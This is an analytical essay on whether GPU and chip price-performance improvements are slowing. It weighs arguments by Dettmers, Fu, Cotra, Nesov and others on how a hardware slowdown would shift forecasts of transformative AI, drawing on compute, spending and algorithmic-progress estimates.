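In the review four years later, Veedrac reported that efficiency had improved about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, an estimate that came from the AI model Claude. At the same pace, the gain would reach roughly eightfold by 2028. This is a strict test of Cannell's forecast, because he expected much of the gain to come from shorter numbers. Comparing new chips at 8 bits with old ones at 16 would double the 2.9-fold figure to nearly six. His tenfold forecast therefore looks about right. At 2.9-fold in four years, efficiency is doubling every 2.6 years, which is much faster than density but slower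 than chip speed. The rest of the increase in speed has come from using more power.

### Dettmers's argument that GPUs no longer improve

Tim Dettmers made the boldest recent version of the claim in December 2025, arguing in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) that the last generation of significant GPU improvements has already arrived. Dettmers, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, is an expert on running AI models with short number formats, so he knows this hardware well.

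His argument starts with the movement of data. Arithmetic takes fewer resources as transistors shrink, but data still has to travel to the arithmetic circuits, and a larger memory is slower because its contents are farther away on average. He says a designer could easily fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough for all of them to be used.

An earlier guide by the same author, *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023), illustrates this with a simplified example in which a GPU without matrix units needs 504 clock cycles to multiply two 32-by-32 grids of numbers, and one with matrix units needs 235. Of those 235 cycles, fetching the numbers from main memory takes 200, moving them within the chip takes 34, and multiplying them takes one, so infinitely fast arithmetic would save only one cycle. Real programs do better by overlapping these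 steps and reusing data, but Dettmers estimated that matrix units were still idle about half the time during the training of a model the size of GPT-3.

From this he concludes that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. He says later gains came from features that designers could add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, HBM, a unit that fetches data in the background, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects that improvements in how whole racks of GPUs work together will run out in 2026 or 2027. AI developers used to get exponentially more computing from better GPUs, and without that they have to pay exponentially more for each further step. He expects them to be able to continue scaling for one or two more years.

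Dan Fu, who teaches at UC San Diego and leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level GPU programs, replied a week later. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software or training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest. He also pointed out that the models people were judging had been trained on older chips, so they didn't yet show the effect of the newest clusters. The two men later debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

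Fu's 20% is on the low side. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, cites published figures of 38% to 43% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and 46% for Google's PaLM. A developer at 20% who caught up with PaLM would gain 2.3-fold. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit training could multiply that by up to four, for a total gain of about ninefold. A developer who already gets 40% and trains with 8-bit numbers has much less to gain. These are also one-time gains, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. Fu's reply shows that existing hardware could support several more years of software progress, but not that the hardware itself will keep improving.

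### Which parts of Dettmers's case hold up

The claim about 2018 is wrong for arithmetic. Half of the features on Dettmers's list (16-bit arithmetic, HBM and matrix units) were already in Nvidia's GPUs by 2017, too early to explain gains after 2018. The unit for fetching data speeds up his own example by only about 15% and doesn't affect peak speed. The remaining feature is shorter number formats, but Epoch's measure of price-performance, which adjusts for the number of bits, still rose at least 2.8-fold in the five years after the A100. Most of that gain must have come from denser chips, more silicon per package and more power.

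His claim about future formats is better supported. His own research indicates that further format changes can save memory only by giving up speed, or gain speed only by using more memory. He does make an exception for better HBM and for packages that combine several pieces of silicon. That exception is large, because these are two of the main ways the industry now improves its chips.

The argument about memory has the strongest support. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 16-bit speed grows about 120-fold in ten years, but memory size and bandwidth take at least 3.3 years to double, so they grow at most about eightfold.

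The gap shows when a chip writes text for a single user. *We wouldn't build a GPU today* gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second, producing one token each time. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the chip does 8 trillion operations a second, well under 1% of its peak. Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the parameters can produce a token for every user. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so the number of users depends on how much memory is left after storing the parameters.

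A modest improvement in memory can therefore also have a large effect. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two Nvidia systems on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 had 1.5 times the memory capacity and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the GB200, with the same memory bandwidth. At the same response speed for each user, it produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU, because the GB200 was short of memory capacity. The gain was smaller at other response speeds, and it would be smaller for a model that fitted easily on both systems. Dettmers is right that memory is the bottleneck, but Nvidia can still improve it.

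## What a hardware slowdown would do to AI timelines

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the computing power that developers can put into training a model. They use an identity with four terms:

*effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × training time × algorithmic progress*

Multiplying spending by price-performance gives the training system's speed in FLOP/s. That speed times the training time in seconds gives training compute, the total number of operations. Algorithmic progress measures how much less compute a given result needs than it did in some starting year. If researchers find a method that halves the compute needed, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

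"Moore's law is dead" is a claim about computation per dollar, which is one of four terms that multiply to give effective compute. If it stopped growing, effective compute would still grow at the combined rate of the other three. How much a hardware slowdown delays a forecast date therefore depends mostly on how fast those three are growing.

Training time has the least room to grow. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. But it thought runs longer than a year were unlikely, because better methods become available during a long run.

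### Moravec, Cotra and the dependence on Moore's law

Forecasters have failed to predict a hardware slowdown before. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations a second. At the rate prices were falling, a $1,000 personal computer would reach that speed by 2030. Neither Moravec nor the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made similar extrapolations, foresaw the end of Dennard scaling and the slower growth in price-performance that followed. GPUs later made up for much of the slowdown. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched at $1,999 in 2025 (under $1,000 in 1988 money), is ten times as fast as the machine Moravec described.

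The best-known modern forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much training compute transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would need, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of a human brain. The most extreme comparison, which counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, gave 10⁴⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and worked out when effective compute would reach them. The median date was in the early 2050s. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years, or grow 1.32-fold a year.

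The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to assuming Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, including enough to simulate evolution.

Cotra's growth rates partly support this. Effective compute was supposed to grow 3.6-fold a year, with hardware accounting for only about a fifth of that growth (measured in logarithms, since growth rates multiply). But spending can't keep multiplying for thirty years, because it would exceed the size of the economy. Without spending growth, hardware contributes 1.32-fold a year and algorithms about 1.3-fold, so hardware supplies half. A forecast centered on the 2050s therefore did depend heavily on chips improving for decades, though "wholly" is too strong.

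### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using a report card that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI's data. Her assumptions about spending and hardware had held up well, but she had underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%, or threefold. Training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year.

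Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She then assumed somewhat slower progress for harder tasks. Later research found that progress is much faster at the frontier than on easy tasks where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had said at the time that algorithmic progress was the part of her model that got the least attention.

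A hardware slowdown could not have offset an error this large. If price-performance had frozen in 2020 and everything else had gone as it did, effective compute would still have grown about 7.6-fold a year, roughly twice the 3.6-fold Cotra expected with improving chips. Alexander puts the required growth in effective compute at about a trillionfold. That would take 22 years at Cotra's rate, 14 years at 7.6-fold a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold, the rate with hardware gains included.

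Alexander never fully understood Nostalgebraist's objection. He saw continued chip progress as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. That comparison makes the assumption look safer than it is, since few experts predict a meteor and many predict a chip slowdown. His better argument is that AI now looks likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption hardly mattered. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the result was 2030. But this argument answers Nostalgebraist only if the early date is correct.

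In a reply on LessWrong, one user disputed the claim that training compute explains the recent progress. The user estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came instead from letting models compute for longer while they answer. The user took this as support for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2021 that some change of method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. A commenter answered that the new method had given about two years of progress almost free, but that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. If so, price-performance still matters, because it also determines how much computation an operator can afford for each answer.

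### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov worked out what happens when spending stops growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, which together would run at about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. By Nesov's estimate, that was a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Improvements in price-performance accounted for a factor of 1.4 a year, and growth in spending accounted for a factor of 2.5.

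If training systems become 3.55 times as fast each year, they will be 2,000 times as fast in 2028 as in 2022. If spending then stays flat, growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. Nesov added that the second increase would also achieve less, because developers will have run out of new human-written text to train on.

The same growth rates show what would happen if hardware stalled instead. The table gives the years needed for a 2,000-fold increase, and its last column adds algorithmic progress of threefold a year.

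| Scenario | Years, training compute | Years, effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and price-performance both keep growing | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Price-performance grows at half its usual rate | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Price-performance freezes | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Spending freezes | 22.6 | 5.3 |
| Spending freezes and price-performance grows at half its usual rate | 45 | 6.0 |
| Both freeze | never | 6.9 |

Hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute and a seventh of the growth in effective compute. If spending keeps growing, a complete freeze in hardware price-performance would add about two years to an eight-year timeline. Halving the rate of hardware progress after spending has stopped growing would add more than twenty years.

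The last column is too optimistic for the scenarios where spending freezes, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. One participant in the discussion guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. The same participant expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

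### Objections to the 22-year figure

Some replies to Nesov argued that the slowdown would be milder because competition would reduce chip sellers' profit margins if demand stopped growing. Nesov calculated that removing those margins entirely would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. If the margins fell before 2030, the savings would speed up the current boom and make the later slowdown look sharper.

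Another reply based its estimate on chip production instead of spending. Its author multiplied three factors and expected each to grow over the next few years: computing speed per square millimetre of chip by about 1.35-fold a year, the world's output of chip area by 1.65-fold, and the share of that output used in one training run by 1.5-fold. Together these roughly match Nesov's 3.55-fold a year. After the boom, a single training run could not keep taking a larger share, but factories would still expand. The author expected output to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. At that rate, 2,000-fold growth would take 17 years.

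Nesov reached a similar figure in a different way. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. By analogy, Nesov allowed spending on the largest training systems to grow about 1.1-fold a year in the long run, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward from 2050 to 2045. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery, so the 1.1-fold rate is only an average.

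However, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, noted that chip companies fund research from chip sales. If spending on AI chips stops growing, their research budgets stop growing too, and Todd thought chips could then almost stop improving. With both spending and price-performance stalled, training compute might take 45 years or more to grow another 2,000-fold.

Nesov replied that chip research takes many years to reach products, so research funded during the current boom could still be improving chips in the 2030s. Todd also conceded that sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough research to keep transistors improving. Neither had evidence on how strongly chip progress responds to research spending. Still, Todd's mechanism is plausible enough that a forecaster shouldn't treat the two terms as independent. The cases in which spending stops and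 chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year are probably too optimistic.

### Spending in 2026

Nesov wrote in 2025 that a $140 billion training system in 2028 was "borderline plausible", but that the $770 billion system the trend required in 2030 probably could not be built unless AI had become much more capable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from more than 500 systems and projected a lower cost of $200 billion for the leading system of 2030, which would have two million chips.

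The $140 billion system now looks more affordable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, so such a system would take about a seventh of one year's total. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nesov's ceiling applied only if AI failed to become a huge commercial success, and such a failure looks less likely now than it did in 2025.

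Spending still has a limit, however. $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculated that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips improve. It considers this feasible only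 if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Total supply is already growing more slowly than the largest systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth showed signs of slowing further, but these were not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips began. Meanwhile, the record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's rate.

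Price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for more than a third of the growth in the 2.5-fold figure. If price-performance stopped improving, new capacity would double every 14 months instead of every nine. This effect is already larger than in Nesov's figures for 2022 to 2026, because spending across the industry is growing more slowly than spending on the largest systems. Hardware will matter even more if the leading developers have to slow their spending growth to the industry's pace.

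### Power, chip supply and construction time

Other limits could slow training before the price of chips does. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that electricity would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. It still thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. That estimate assumes that chips become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that developers use 8-bit numbers and that training runs last three times as long. Without the gain in efficiency, the run would need more than 20 gigawatts, about the average power use of all US data centers combined in 2024. According to the analysis, a single site could feasibly supply 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the developer would have to spread the run over many sites. Slower gains in energy efficiency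 could therefore hold developers back even if they could afford the chips.

Larger computing projects take longer to complete. A company can buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about six months, but a new data center takes one or two years and a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035. Some builders have been much faster, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, which built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

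So far these delays have not slowed OpenAI's spending. The estimate was based on growth of 2.2-fold a year, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The strain has raised prices instead. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a customer renting the same chip got almost a quarter less computing per dollar. Forecasters could easily mistake such a shortage for the end of Moore's law.

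### Forecasts centered on 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

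Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI causes most of the speed-up. From this they calculate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

A forecast this short leaves almost no time for a hardware slowdown to have an effect. Suppose a milestone is one year away and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. If price-performance stopped improving today, the milestone would arrive about two months late. The delay would be even shorter in practice, because Nvidia has already begun shipping the Rubin chips that developers will use in 2027. Faster research also speeds up algorithmic progress, so hardware accounts for a smaller share of the growth in effective compute.

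The forecasts could easily be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the estimate covers one company. Less than three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They also expected growth in training compute to slow, before counting any help from AI in research.

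If AI has not automated its own research by about 2030, hardware progress will matter much more to timelines. Spending would probably be near its limit by then, and Epoch predicts that GPU speed will plateau between 2027 and 2035. Suppose transformative AI needs 1,000 times more effective compute. At the growth rates of the early 2020s, that increase would take 2.9 years, or 3.4 if price-performance stopped improving. If spending were flat and a shortage of compute for experiments had slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same increase would take 9 years with price-performance still growing 1.4-fold a year, 12 with it growing at half that rate, and 17 with no growth.
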